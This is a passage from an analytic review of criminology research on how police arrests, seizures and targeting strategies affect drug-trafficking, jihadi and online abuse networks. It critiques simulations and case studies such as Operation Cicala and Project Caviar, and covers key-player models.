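| Delete the best-connected 20% of vendors | about 34 | no significant change |
| Delete the least-connected 20% of buyers | about 1,425 | −13.2% |
| Cut vendors' accumulated ratings by 20% | none | −13.1% |

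Removing 34 vendors presumably had so little effect because their customers moved to the other 135. On a real market, the smaller vendors might not have enough stock to serve all those customers. Removing 40% of vendors, about 68, reduced purchases steeply, and removing more added little. At these higher levels, removing vendors worked better than either of the other attacks. Doubling the number of hubs that police can reach may therefore turn an operation that achieves almost nothing into one that seriously damages the market.

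Cutting vendors' ratings works by making purchases look riskier. A 20% cut takes 100 points from a vendor who has 500 but only two from a vendor who has ten, so the bigger vendor's lead shrinks from 490 points to 392. Some buyers then prefer not to buy. In the simulation, the number of people who bought nothing rose by 372, or 20.4%, and most of them would otherwise have bought very little. Police could try this without identifying anyone, for example by posting fake reviews. But Duxbury and Haynie did not test whether police could lower ratings, only what would happen if ratings fell, and a market's operators would probably delete reviews they recognised as fake.

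The 20% levels do not represent equal effort. Police would have to find 1,425 anonymous buyers in many countries but only 34 anonymous vendors, although finding the vendors would also be difficult. Removing the buyers prevented roughly 750 purchases, or about one for every two people removed. Many of these buyers were likely to stop anyway, and Duxbury and Haynie attribute the result to incapacitation rather than deterrence, meaning that the removed buyers could no longer buy but the others were not discouraged.

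The paper's overall ranking of the attacks is hard to accept, and its results for each level are a safer guide. It reports that, with the level held constant, removing buyers prevented 2,404 purchases on average and removing vendors 611. But removing buyers was ahead by about 750 purchases at the 20% level, and removing vendors prevented more at higher levels. If removing vendors did better at all three higher levels, the average lead for removing buyers across the four levels cannot be more than about 190 (750 divided by four), yet the reported gap is nearly 1,800.

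Duxbury and Haynie also argue that an attack makes the market more vulnerable to the next one. Cautious buyers concentrate on the vendors with the best reputations, which makes sense for each buyer but leaves the market more dependent on a few vendors. Their evidence is a change in two measures of the network's structure, one of which reflects how unevenly ties are distributed. By the same measures, the original market had looked easy to break up, yet in the simulation it could lose its 34 biggest vendors with little effect. Simulating a second attack would be a better test of their argument.

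The simulated buyers' preferences also stay fixed at values estimated from a market that nobody had attacked, so buyers weigh a purchase the same way after seeing 34 vendors disappear as they did before. If real buyers took the disappearances as a sign that police were watching, arresting hubs would deter more purchases than the simulation suggests.

### A cocaine business in Naples

An organisation has to pay its members and suppliers, so an arrest can also destroy it by leaving it short of money. Manzi and Calderoni's agent-based model tracks these finances in detail. They based it on Operation Beluga, a five-year investigation of the Di Lauro clan of the Camorra, the mafia of Naples and its region. The case's 984-page court order draws on 172 ledgers, seized by police, that recorded drug sales by retailer.

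The simulated group starts with 44 members. Five traffickers buy cocaine wholesale, five packagers divide it into doses and 34 retailers sell it on the street. The group packages and sells cocaine every day. Each week it pays wages, bribes, legal fees and support for the families of arrested members. Each month the traffickers decide whether to buy more cocaine, depending on the price, the stock they have left, the state of the market and their own experience.

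The group can recruit at most one person per role per day, and only if it can afford the wages. It collapses if it runs out of money or if a role stays empty for 30 days. In the 2026 version of the model, about 97% of collapses came from lack of money, although arrests had often caused the shortage. A map of the group's ties would not show most of this, because a group can remain fully connected and still be unable to pay for its next shipment.

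*The resilience of drug trafficking organizations* (Manzi and Calderoni, 2024) used the model to compare arrests of people in different roles. Losing traffickers did the most damage to the group's survival, size and revenue. Losing retailers also hurt it substantially, while losing packagers had a limited effect. These results are plausible because traffickers have contacts and skills that are hard to replace, and retailers bring in all the money.

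The result supports human capital targeting more strongly than the simulated arrests on the fixed Montagna networks did, because the outcomes include whether the business keeps running. A trafficker also acts as a broker between the group and its suppliers, but the model leaves the suppliers out of the network. Betweenness centrality calculated among the 44 members would therefore miss the tie that makes him most valuable. Calculations based on a police map of only one group could easily miss such ties too.

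Targeting members by role is also practical, because police often learn early in an investigation who sells and who supplies, long before they could map the network reliably. But traffickers are among the hardest members to arrest, so Manzi and Calderoni advise police to weigh the value of targeting each role against their means of reaching the people in it.

### Secure and efficient groups

In the 2026 study, Manzi and Calderoni chose the arrested members at random, arguing that in large raids police arrest whoever they have evidence against and seldom follow a network ranking. The study therefore cannot show whether hubs or brokers make better targets. It tests whether an organisation that favours efficiency or one that favours security is more likely to survive a raid.

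In the simulation, a setting between 0 and 1 controls how the group trades off efficiency against security. An efficient group, at 0.8, accepts riskier market conditions, keeps more cocaine in stock and chooses partners mainly for their skill. A secure group, at 0.4, waits for better conditions and prefers partners it already trusts. After the first year, efficient groups held 8.8 kg of cocaine on average and secure ones 7.0 kg.

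In one set of simulations, every group faced a single raid after two years. In another set, the number, size and timing of raids depended on how exposed the group was. The table shows the percentage of groups still active after five years, with 1,000 simulated groups in each condition.

| Members arrested per raid | Same raid: secure | Same raid: intermediate | Same raid: efficient | Raids by exposure: secure | Raids by exposure: intermediate | Raids by exposure: efficient |
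|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No raid | 48.4 | 77.4 | 84.6 | – | – | – |
| 10% | 16.5 | 31.9 | 49.1 | 21.3 | 28.0 | 26.2 |
| 20% | 15.2 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 18.4 | 24.2 | 11.3 |
| 40% | 14.9 | 20.2 | 19.2 | 17.3 | 15.8 | 10.3 |
| 60% | 12.4 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 13.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 |

(Two figures for efficient groups are uncertain. The paper's appendix gives 49.9 where its text gives 49.1, and the text implies about 4.8 where the appendix gives 10.3 for raids by exposure at 40%.)

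Without a raid, efficient groups survive far more often than secure ones because they earn more and can absorb losses. After two years a typical group has about 64 members, so a 10% raid removes six or seven people. Secure groups have so little to spare that a raid of this size cuts their survival rate from 48.4% to 16.5%. Arresting six times as many people lowers it only to 12.4%. Efficient groups survive small raids much more often, but their survival rate falls more with each increase in the size of the raid.

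When all groups face the same raid, secure groups overtake efficient ones only if police arrest 60% of members. Their lead is then two percentage points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 groups of each kind. The evidence is stronger that the efficient groups' large advantage disappears as raids get bigger.

The reversal is much clearer when raids depend on exposure. Efficient groups then do worse than secure ones at every raid size except 10% of members. However, intermediate groups have the highest survival rate at both 10% and 20%, so secure groups come first only at the two largest raid sizes.

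### How much of the reversal is an assumption

In the simulations where raids depended on exposure, Manzi and Calderoni scheduled an average of 2.5 raids for each efficient group and one for each secure group. When the nominal share of arrests was 20%, police arrested 22–24% of an efficient group and 16–18% of a secure group. Raids also tended to come earlier for efficient groups.

The model thus assumes that secure groups are harder to detect, and then finds that they survive better when detection leads to heavy losses. Manzi and Calderoni acknowledge this, explaining that efficient groups would always win if efficiency carried no extra risk, so the model needed some penalty to represent the trade-off. They found no data on how many raids each kind of group typically faces, so they chose the numbers after considering several plausible combinations. A smaller difference in exposure might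 have left efficient groups ahead at 20% as well.

The results still suggest that the benefit of security would come from avoiding raids, which secure groups did better than efficient ones. But among groups that experienced a single raid with 20% of members arrested, fewer than 30% of secure groups survived, compared with just over 40% of efficient groups. In a separate test, changing only the size of raids made a modest difference, which suggests that their number and timing matter more.

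If investigators find a way to detect secure groups, such as an informant or access to an encrypted phone service, those groups lose their main protection and may have little money to fall back on. A simulated 10% fall in prices reduced the survival of secure groups by more than 20 percentage points and that of efficient groups by nearly 15, which also suggests that secure groups are financially fragile. The paper describes these as wholesale prices, but cheaper supplies should help a group that buys wholesale, so the result makes sense only if street prices fell too.

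Secure and efficient groups face different risks even in the scenario where every group suffers the same raid. The model also includes routine arrests of one member at a time, with a monthly probability of 10% for secure groups and 90% for efficient ones. Over five years this amounts to about six arrests for a secure group and 54 for an efficient one, if both survive. Efficient groups can usually replace the arrested members, which is part of why they do so well without a raid.

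The results also depend on which settings are compared. Manzi and Calderoni tested groups at the extremes but left them out of the main results because outcomes at each extreme varied little. At 0 and 0.2, the most secure settings, more than 95% of groups collapsed in every condition. At 1, the most efficient setting, only about 20% collapsed even under intensive enforcement, far fewer than for any raided group in the table. This counts against a general rule that groups under heavy pressure do better by becoming more secure. It may also mean that the model gives too small a penalty to groups that take every risk.

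An agency that judged the raids only by the revenue of surviving groups would greatly underestimate their effect. In the scenario where every group faced the same raid, about nine in ten efficient groups had collapsed by the end when police arrested 60% of members. Those still in business earned an average of €42,900 a day, almost the same as the €43,000 earned by groups that faced no raid. The model does not show whether rivals would have taken over the failed groups' customers.

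### Early raids

When raids depended on exposure, they could take place every six months from month 15 to month 51. Groups were least likely to survive a raid on one of the first three of these seven dates, and much more likely to survive a raid on one of the last two. Manzi and Calderoni conclude that police do more damage by striking before a group has consolidated, which agrees with Duijn and colleagues' advice on the Dutch cannabis network.

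Part of this difference comes from how they measured survival. They counted the groups still active at the end of month 60, so a group raided in month 15 had 45 months to fail, while one raided in month 51 had only nine. Even if raids left every group equally weak, regardless of age, more of the groups raided early would fail by month 60. Counting survivors two years after each raid would be fairer but would require longer simulations.

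Shifting a raid by only three months had a smaller effect. Manzi and Calderoni simulated a single raid on about 10% of members at the end of the second year, then moved it to month 21 or month 27. The earlier raid modestly reduced survival for all three kinds of group, while the later raid slightly improved it for efficient groups only. These shifts are too short to show what would happen if police waited two more years for better evidence.

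In the Naples model, repeated raids also reduced survival, particularly when they came close together. This fits da Cunha and Gonçalves's suggestion that police strike again before a network recovers. A second raid soon after the first would hit a group that still had less stock, fewer sellers and more families to support.

### Dutch networks with specialised roles

In a model by van Elteren and colleagues, people choose whether to take part in crime and whom to know, two choices that the Naples model does not include. The model appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that December. An earlier model, in van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2024), *Criminal organizations exhibit hysteresis, resilience, and robustness by balancing security and efficiency*, let people choose whether to take part in crime but kept their ties fixed.

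The preprint's data came from Dutch police intelligence up to 2023. The researchers kept connections that appeared in several independent sources and dropped people whose role was unknown, which reduced 8,995 entries to a network of 603 ties among 295 people. There are 20 roles, such as trader or electrician, and some people have as many as nine. Most ties connect people with different roles, as one would expect if criminals look for partners with skills they lack.

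In the model, an organisation is any set of people who can reach one another within two steps and who together fill all the necessary roles. A person who is active in crime receives

payoff = b × A − c × N

where N is the number of organisations the person could belong to and A is the number of those in which everyone is active. The benefit b comes only from organisations that are fully active, but the cost c applies to all of them, since every additional connection makes the person more visible. Someone who is not active receives nothing and pays nothing.

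People do not always choose the better option. The probability of accepting a change that would raise the payoff by G is

1/(1 + e^(−G/ε))

where a larger ε means more random decisions. The same rule applies when people consider adding or dropping a tie. The researchers adjusted c/b and ε until the simulated network resembled the Dutch one, and arrived at c/b = 0.11 and ε = 11.

Suppose b is 1 and a woman could belong to 200 organisations, 20 of them fully active. Being active would earn her 20 and cost her 22, a loss of 2, so there is a 45% probability that she chooses it. Police then arrest a contact through whom she could reach 100 of the organisations, none of them fully active. Her cost falls to 11 and her payoff rises to 9, which raises the probability to 69%. The arrest makes crime more attractive to her because she keeps all her income and is less exposed.

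The result would be different if the same contact had also belonged to all 20 active organisations. She would then have 80 possible organisations and no income, a loss of 8.8, and the probability would fall to 31%. Whether a broker is worth arresting depends on whether other people's active business relies on him, which neither his number of ties nor his betweenness measures.

### Arrests that fade or backfire

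Van Elteren and colleagues simulated three kinds of intervention. An arrest cut all of a person's ties but left their willingness to offend unchanged. "Cooperation", which represents recruiting informants, made an active person inactive. "Reintegration" gave a person new ties at random. The researchers chose targets at random, by role, or by measures such as degree and betweenness. After the intervention, people could form new ties only with contacts of their contacts.

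Arresting people with high betweenness reduced crime more than the other arrest strategies did, but only temporarily. It also lowered the number of ties at first. After random arrests, many networks returned to their earlier state. Arresting people by role could increase or decrease criminal activity.

The randomness of members' decisions in the model may explain why the effect of arresting brokers faded. When decisions are fairly predictable, the same costs and benefits can lead to several stable states with different levels of crime, and a large enough shock might push the network from one to another. When decisions are very random, there is only one stable state, and the network drifts back to it after any shock. The preprint describes the Dutch network's randomness as moderate in one sentence and high in the next, so it is unclear how easily an arrest could move the network to a stable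 state with less crime.

In some simulations, interventions made crime more common but left fewer ties for police to see. Van Elteren and colleagues call this "criminal opacity amplification". It resembles the example of the woman whose exposure fell after her contact's arrest.

However, the rules make this combination likely. Inactive people gain and lose nothing from their ties, so they add and drop them at random, and in a population with no crime about half of all possible ties exist. Active people are penalized for exposure and keep far fewer, about 5% of possible ties in the simulation that best matches the Dutch data. The network therefore tends to become sparser when more people become active, whatever the reason. On a real police map, by contrast, people who leave crime usually disappear instead of acquiring hundreds of new contacts.

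The researchers' measure of the effect also favours large effects. For each simulation, they took the largest departure from the earlier level of crime, up or down, at any time after the intervention, to catch brief surges that an average would hide. But crime in these simulations fluctuates anyway, so even an intervention with no effect would produce some departure. The preprint reports that similar falls in crime did not occur before the intervention, but the rises need the same check.

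The police data also don't confirm that crackdowns make networks less visible. In its account of the study, the University of Amsterdam describes this as a pattern in the intelligence data that the model reproduced. But in the preprint, the data form a single network covering more than a decade, with no comparison of networks before and after a crackdown, and the interventions happen only in the simulation. The simulation also doesn't fully match that network. The preprint reports that 3% of possible ties exist in the data and 5% in the simulation, though 603 ties among 295 people is only 1.4%.

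Some of the preprint's conclusions contradict each other. It says that recruiting informants worked best when police chose the people with the most ties, but also that it worked best when they chose at random. Its abstract describes sparse networks as more resilient, but its explanation of the results for artificial networks says denser ones are. These contradictions affect the advice on informants and on which networks to attack, but not the finding that the benefits of arresting brokers were temporary.

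The abstract that van Elteren and colleagues published in December 2025 repeats the preprint's main claims but corrects an important mistake. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that "deactivating" people, which they compared to social reintegration, can increase criminal coordination. A reader could conclude that helping offenders to leave crime backfires. In the published version, they wrote instead that increasing a person's connections can have this effect. This matches the simulation, where reintegration gave people new ties without making them stop offending. A real reintegration programme would try both to give people new ties and to stop them offending.

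## Case studies of networks before and after arrests or seizures

Researchers can see how a real network responds to an arrest only if police keep watching it afterwards, which they rarely do. An arrest warns the other members, so investigators usually gather evidence against the whole group and then arrest as many people as they can at about the same time. The wiretaps and the data they provide end at that point. Two drug investigations are exceptions, one because two prosecutors' offices failed to coordinate, the other because police chose to seize drugs and leave the smugglers free.

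### The arrest of a hub and broker in Operation Cicala

The first case is Operation Cicala, the Italian investigation that Catlin and colleagues used to track how people's importance changed over time. *Come at the king, you best not miss* (Berlusconi, 2021) had earlier compared the same network before and after police arrested number 3 in June 2009.

Number 3 owned a transport company, and his couriers often hid drugs among the legal goods in its trucks. He bought from suppliers in Spain, including a small group of Romanians, and connected them with wholesale dealers in Italy. He had ties to 26 of the 62 other people in the network, more than anyone else, and the highest betweenness, so an analyst would have chosen him whether looking for a hub or a broker.

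Two anti-mafia offices were watching number 3 when he was arrested. The office in Trento decided it had enough evidence and moved to have its suspects detained, including number 3, whom no analyst had singled out. The office in Reggio Calabria, which ran Operation Cicala, went on monitoring the others for another year. Berlusconi attributes the arrest to miscommunication between the two offices.

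She divided the investigation into one period before the arrest and two after it. Density is the share of all possible ties that exist.

| | Before the arrest (217 days) | First period after (197 days) | Second period after (197 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 63 | 68 | 55 |
| Ties | 146 | 110 | 91 |
| Average ties per person | 4.63 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Density | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Most ties held by one person | 26 | 19 | 18 |
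| Degree centralisation | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Drug consignments | 10 | 1 | 3 |

The last row matters most because it measures output. Before the arrest, the group organised nine cocaine consignments of 5.2 to 14.6 kg each and one 225 kg consignment of hashish. Police seized half of these, and the group kept going by finding new buyers to finance the next purchase. In the six months after the arrest, it completed only one import, 6.8 kg of cocaine. It had lost the trucks and the Romanian suppliers.

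The remaining members still knew other suppliers in Spain and began moving the drugs by car. They brought in 12 kg of cocaine in March 2010 and more in May, and in June they organised a 61 kg shipment of hashish, which police seized. The group averaged about one consignment every 66 days, compared with one every 22 days before the arrest. In July 2010 police arrested most of the members, and the group ended.

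The group's activity fell sharply for about half a year after it lost one very well-placed man, though the loss may not have caused the fall. By the time police closed the case, the group had recovered perhaps a third of its earlier pace. Whether that counts as resilience depends, as Berlusconi says, on what the police hoped to achieve. The result could please an agency that wanted less cocaine to reach Italy that autumn, but would disappoint one that expected the group to collapse, which only mass arrests achieved. Even after those arrests, other suppliers probably served the market. Global Initiative (2025), an organisation that studies organised crime, evaluated several major enforcement efforts against drug markets, including the operation against the encrypted phone service Sky ECC, and found no lasting effect on the markets from any of them.

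### Caution, kinship and the missing efficiency gain

Berlusconi concludes that the members favoured security over efficiency after the arrest. For each period, she fitted an exponential random graph model, which estimates what makes a tie between two people more or less likely. Before the arrest, high-status members had more ties than others of comparable position, and people at the same stage of the supply chain tended to work together. Neither pattern was statistically significant in the next period. In the last period, chains of indirect contact were more common than the rest of the model would predict.

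The estimated effect of high status stopped being significant, but it fell only from 0.51 to 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.2 in each period, so it may not have changed. More concretely, the wiretaps show that after the arrest number 2, a trafficker from the same 'Ndrangheta family as number 3, avoided direct contact with some buyers in Calabria and passed messages through number 1, who lived there.

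The members' precautions against wiretaps hardly changed after the arrest, because they had always assumed that police were listening. From the start, they used nicknames and code words and often replaced their SIM cards. Number 3 had told an associate that the phones were tapped, but the members still discussed drugs on them both before and after the arrest.

Family ties helped hold the group together. Other things being equal, being related multiplied the odds that two people worked together by about 13 before the arrest, 7 in the following period and 28 in the last one. Kinship was clearly important throughout, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that it became more important under pressure. Shared membership of the 'Ndrangheta or another criminal organisation also made cooperation more likely, though by less. A smuggler who has just lost a partner can turn to a cousin without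 first checking whether the cousin is reliable or an informer, which saves time when strangers are most dangerous. Berlusconi thinks the overlap between family and criminal ties may have helped the group adapt.

An arrest can also weaken the positions of the arrested person's relatives. Number 3's wife and sons lost importance after his arrest, presumably because they had been useful to the others mainly through him.

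The Cicala case conflicts with the simulation by Duijn and colleagues, in which a cannabis network that replaced its lost members often became more efficient. The Cicala network became sparser, and its members relied more on indirect contact. Density rose slightly at the end, but only because there were fewer people to connect. The number of ties kept falling, from 110 to 91, so the rise does not indicate renewed efficiency.

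Berlusconi suggests that simulations may underrate how hard it is to recruit under pressure. A replacement for number 3 would have needed a way of moving drugs across borders, contacts among suppliers, and the trust of the other members. The simulation fills the vacancy with someone who has the right skills and leaves out the suspicion about informers that can follow an arrest. The two studies are not fully comparable, however, because Duijn and colleagues looked at how easily members could reach one another, while Berlusconi's evidence is mostly about the number and kind of ties they had. Police also ended the Cicala network 13 months after the arrest, so the case cannot rule out a later gain in efficiency. It does count against the stronger idea that losing a key member benefits a network, at least within the first year.

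### How much the arrest explains

Removing number 3 and his 26 ties from the first-period network leaves 62 people with 120 ties between them, an average of 3.87 each. His removal alone accounts for more than half of the fall in average ties from 4.63 to 3.24, even if no one else became more careful. The later periods were also 20 days shorter, so police had slightly less time to record contacts.

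High turnover seems to have been normal for this group, even without an arrest. After the arrest, only 27 of the 63 people from the first period remained, and 41 new ones appeared. Turnover was similar between the second and third periods, when 25 of 68 people remained and 30 new ones appeared, although Berlusconi describes no comparable arrest at that point. Some of the turnover reflected a change in the business. Catlin and colleagues describe a buyer, number 5, who began supplying hashish and brought in associates to help him, and the number of Moroccans in the network rose from 12 to 21 between the last two periods.

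Another doubt is that the number of phone calls began to fall in May 2009, the month before the arrest, so something else must have started the decline. Seizures are the most obvious explanation. The group had just lost about five consignments in seven months, and its members may have been nervous and short of money. But the group had organised ten consignments despite those seizures, and consignments dropped suddenly to one only after it lost number 3 and his trucks. The arrest probably did much of the damage, but it is impossible to say how much.

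The ideal comparison group would be a similar ring that suffered the same seizures but kept its key player. The closest match Berlusconi could find was a drug network studied by Bright and Delaney, which police watched continually but never directly targeted. Over time it moved from security towards efficiency and higher profits, the opposite of what happened in Cicala. This fits the view that police pressure makes groups cautious, but the two networks also differed in many other ways.

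Police may also have missed people who joined later and kept off the known phones, which would make the group look smaller and less active than it was. Berlusconi gives two reasons to think investigators found most of the newcomers: the number of tapped lines kept growing, and members seldom referred to calls that police had not already intercepted. The group could still have arranged a shipment entirely in person. One missed consignment in the first period after the arrest would double the recorded total of one, so that figure is less certain than the general direction of change.

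### Seizures without arrests in the Caviar network

Project Caviar comes close to separating the effect of losing drugs from the effect of losing people. Between 1994 and 1996, police in Montreal, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and agencies in six other countries investigated a group that imported hashish and cocaine. According to *Criminal Networks Analysis in Missing Data scenarios through Graph Distances* (2021), the police agencies seized 11 consignments and arrested nobody until the end. The resulting network has 110 people and excludes 208 others who had no part in the trafficking.

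Caviar was organised for efficiency. *A Synthetic Network Generator for Covert Network Analytics* (2020) compares it with Ciel, another Montreal hashish ring, and finds that Caviar's managers had strong ties to the members of their own groups, which made those members easier to direct. The efficiency–security trade-off implies that such a group can give up a good deal of efficiency for security when police start to interfere.

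Morselli and Petit (2007) used the intercepted communications to follow the network as the seizures mounted. The network became less centralised, and different members became most critical to it during the investigation. Nobody had gone to prison, so the new central members cannot have been replacing imprisoned ones.

A likely explanation is that investors and partners lose confidence in an organiser whose shipments are seized. If police took his last two loads, the people who paid for them have reason to try someone else's route, and they may start talking to each other directly instead of through him. This can't be checked properly from the records. Morselli (2009), in *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug-Importation Network*, tried to work out how the losses were divided among participants, but the conversations were too ambiguous. He also had no import prices and had to value the seized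 drugs at wholesale prices, which overstates what the group lost.

Members of Caviar became more or less central while police were seizing only drugs, which weakens any claim that number 3's arrest caused the shifts in Cicala. Some of the newcomers who became prominent in the Italian case might have done so even if number 3 had still been at work. The shifts in Caviar also mean that police who use a list of hubs to choose whom to arrest can make that list out of date through their own seizures.

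Morselli and Petit also suggest that flexibility, usually thought to make a group resilient, may contribute to a worse collapse under intensive police control. A rigid group that loses three shipments might give up, or at least stop for a year. A flexible one finds another courier and another route, and if the phones are tapped, each new attempt gives police another shipment to seize and more people to listen to. By the time police make arrests, they have evidence against members who would have stayed in the background had the original organisers kept control.

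This account is plausible, but Caviar alone is a weak test of it. Police decided when the case would end, so the end date is poor evidence of how long the group could have survived. There is also no similar ring to compare it with that responded to its losses by lying low. Groups that did so successfully may never have become case files. This problem affects case-study evidence in general, because the best-documented networks are the ones that police eventually broke up.

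### Two Dutch jihadi networks

Comparing two cases can show that either one alone would have been misleading. Diviák, van Nassau and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics and disruption*, followed two Dutch jihadi networks, of 57 and 26 people, before and after police intervened. They expected the members to seek security and conceal themselves as far as possible. The larger network became less cohesive, as expected, but the smaller one became more cohesive.

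Members of the two networks nevertheless behaved in similar ways. Diviák and colleagues used the kind of actor-oriented model that Diviák later applied to a street gang, and found triadic closure in both networks, meaning that people formed ties with the contacts of their contacts. Members also relied on relationships that predated the network, most clearly in the larger one. Police had disrupted the larger network's structure, but in the smaller one the same habits drew the remaining members closer together.

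Size may be part of the reason. In a group of 26, many people already share a contact, so a few introductions can connect nearly everyone, whereas in a group of 57 the same number may only add ties within separate circles of friends, with little contact between them. With only two networks to compare, however, any other difference between them would explain the contrast equally well.

Some measures of cohesion, such as density, can also rise without any new ties. A network of 26 people might have a core of ten who all know one another and 16 outer members who each know only one person, a member of the core. It has 61 ties and a density of 0.19. If eight of the outer members leave out of fear, the density rises to 0.35, although the core is unchanged. The police would benefit from having scared off half the outer members, but would be worse off if those were the people most likely to report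 an attack.

That picture of a core and a periphery is realistic. *Structure, positions and mechanisms* (2024) analyses two Dutch Salafi-jihadi networks of the same sizes, 57 and 26, which are probably the same networks. In each, a densely connected core met often in "radicalizing settings". Arresting a hub does not close these settings. If the remaining members keep meeting there every week, they can rebuild their ties without having to search for anyone, and police might do better to act on the setting as well as the person.

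The period may also affect how a network changes after an arrest. De Bie, de Poot and colleagues used police data from 2000 to 2013 to compare three networks in *Changing organizational structures of jihadist networks in the Netherlands*. They describe a move from hierarchical cells, led by veterans of foreign conflicts, to flat, dense groups of homegrown radicals with less clearly divided tasks. A network undergoing that change could become denser in the months after an arrest for reasons unrelated to the police.

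### Real arrests and ideal targets on the dark web

The last case allows a comparison between the people police arrested and those an algorithm would have chosen, but it cannot show how a network recovers. From 2014 to 2016 the Brazilian Federal Police monitored a forum for child sexual abuse material on Tor, a system that hides its users' identities. They identified and arrested 182 users and rescued at least six children. In *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation*, da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues (2020) mapped the forum as a network of 10,407 users, with a tie from one user to another if the first had viewed the second's posts.

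Only 769 of these users had posted any material. Nearly all belonged to a core of 766 people who could all reach one another by following the direction of the ties. The police did well at finding this core, which contained 170 of the 182 people they arrested.

The arrests broke up the core no better than random removals would have. They removed 22% of its members, and its largest connected part shrank by 23%. The most effective algorithm, which ranked users by a form of betweenness that took account of the number of views and recomputed the ranking after each removal, would have shrunk the core by 37% with the same number of targets. Even this algorithm had to remove about 60% of the members to break up the core completely, whereas removing 2% was enough to separate the communities in the federal police's general intelligence database. The core was harder to break up because it was dense.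 On average, about 147 other core members had viewed each member's posts, so removing any one person left many other routes.

Ten users had attracted 29% of all views, and police arrested eight of them. The arrested users accounted for 58% of views, while the same number of most-viewed users would have accounted for 92%. On both measures, the police achieved a little over 60% of the maximum possible, but the measures differ in how far the arrests beat chance. Picking 170 posters at random would have removed about 22% of views on average, less than half of what the police achieved.

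The investigators managed it without any network analysis. They gave first priority to users who appeared to be abusing children themselves, then to those who shared the most material, and then to those who only downloaded it. They had to depart from this order a few times because some users hid their identities better than others and the law limited how long the investigation could last. These limits did not apply to the algorithm. Rescuing a child was also a good reason to pursue some users even if few people had seen their posts, but neither fragmentation nor views measures rescues.

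da Cunha and colleagues recommend that police dealing with similar forums target the users who attract the most views instead of trying to break the network's connections. For a forum this seems right. A tie here records only that someone looked at a post, and users do not need a chain of acquaintances to reach one another's material, because the site makes it available to all of them. Fragmenting the map would therefore say little about whether the forum still worked.

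Their estimate of the benefit is probably too high, however, because it subtracts every view that an arrested user had received, as if the viewers would have looked at nothing else. The researchers themselves think that users wanted the material regardless of who posted it. If so, many would have turned to the remaining posters, as buyers did in Duxbury and Haynie's simulation of a drug market when the largest vendors disappeared. The loss would last only if the arrested users had supplied material that nobody else could replace. The data cannot show whether it would have lasted, because they combine the whole period into a single map, and a court order shut the forum down once the investigation was over.

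## Statistical studies of removing leaders and key players

Nobody knows how the Cicala smugglers would have fared if number 3 had stayed free. With records of hundreds of removals, though, a researcher can estimate the average effect by comparing groups that lost a member with similar groups that did not. Similar groups are hard to find because leaders are not caught at random. A boss may be caught because his informers have deserted him or his money has run out. His group might then have collapsed anyway, and the comparison would overstate the effect of removing him. It can also understate the effect if police target the fastest-growing groups.

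Norwegian data show that this selection problem can reverse the apparent effect of imprisonment. *Incarceration Spillovers in Criminal and Family Networks* (Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues, 2018) examined how a defendant's imprisonment affects his criminal associates. A simple comparison suggests that their offending rises slightly. But Norwegian courts assign most cases to judges at random, and some judges imprison far more defendants than others. The researchers compared the associates of defendants assigned to strict and lenient judges, and found that a defendant's imprisonment lowered an associate's chance of facing a new charge over the next four years by 51 percentage points.

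This result has little to do with hubs or bosses. It applies to borderline defendants, whose sentence depends on which judge they get, whereas any judge would imprison a cartel leader. About 90% of the prisoners served less than a year, so their absence cannot explain an effect that lasted four years. Bhuller and colleagues think the education and job training in Norwegian prisons helped the prisoners become a better influence on their friends, which would be rehabilitation rather than network disruption.

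### The key player

Borgatti's key players, from the section on fixed networks, are the people whose removal most fragments a network. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks*, use the same term for the person whose removal most reduces the group's total activity, such as the amount of crime it commits. Their model assumes that a person gains more from crime when his associates are active, because they share tips, skills or work.

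In a simplified version, person i chooses an amount of crime x(i) to maximise

x(i) − ½x(i)² + a Σ x(i)x(j)

The first term is what he earns, the second is the cost of his effort, and the sum, over his associates j, is the benefit of having active associates. The number a measures how strong that influence is. He does best by choosing

x(i) = 1 + a Σ x(j)

so he commits one unit of crime on his own account and a further amount in proportion to what his associates do. They respond to him in the same way. If a is small enough for this feedback to settle down, everyone's crime equals a measure called Bonacich centrality, b(i). It counts every route through the network that starts at i, including routes that double back, and gives a route of k steps a weight of aᵏ.

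Removing someone eliminates his own crime and also the encouragement that passed through him. The total loss is

c(i) = b(i)² / m(i)

where m(i) is the weighted count of routes that start and end at i. Any route that passes through i consists of one part that arrives at him and another that leaves, which gives b(i) × b(i) combinations. A route that visits him several times can be split at any of those visits, so the product counts it more than once, and dividing by m(i) corrects for this. The key player is the person with the highest c(i), which Ballester and colleagues call intercentrality.

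In the network of seven from the first section, where D links two triangles through C and E, the best target depends on how strongly people influence one another:

| Person removed | Degree | Betweenness | Fall in total crime, a = 0.2 | Fall in total crime, a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (same for B, F, G) | 2 | 0 | 2.8 | 62.4 |
| C (same for E) | 3 | 8 | 3.7 | 77.5 |
| D | 2 | 9 | 3.0 | 79.5 |

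Before any arrest, total crime is 13.0 when influence is weak (a = 0.2) and 109.5 when it is strong (a = 0.4). C and E are the most active members in both cases. With weak influence, removing one of them also reduces crime the most. With strong influence, encouragement passes back and forth between the two triangles many times, so D becomes the key player even though he commits less crime himself. In an 11-person example from Ballester and colleagues, the person bridging two groups of five similarly overtakes a better-connected member as the key player when a rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

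Unlike degree and betweenness, intercentrality accounts for how much crime people commit and how strongly they influence one another, directly or indirectly. Police cannot calculate it from a map of the network alone because they also need an estimate of a. The best single target may also not belong to the best pair. If a is 0.4, arresting D and C leaves 18.3 units of crime, while arresting C and E leaves only 7.7.

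The model also allows for competition, in which each person's crime makes crime less profitable for everybody else. If this effect is equally strong between all members, the key player is the same as without competition, but removing him reduces crime by less because the others have one fewer competitor. In the model, ties never change, so nobody looks for a replacement.

### A first test in Sweden

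Lindquist and Zenou (2014), in *Key Players in Co-Offending Networks*, applied the formula to Swedish police records. They linked people whom police suspected of committing a crime together between 2000 and 2002, which gave networks containing 15,205 people. They estimated *a* at about 0.17. At that strength, C and E would be the key players in the network of seven, ahead of D.

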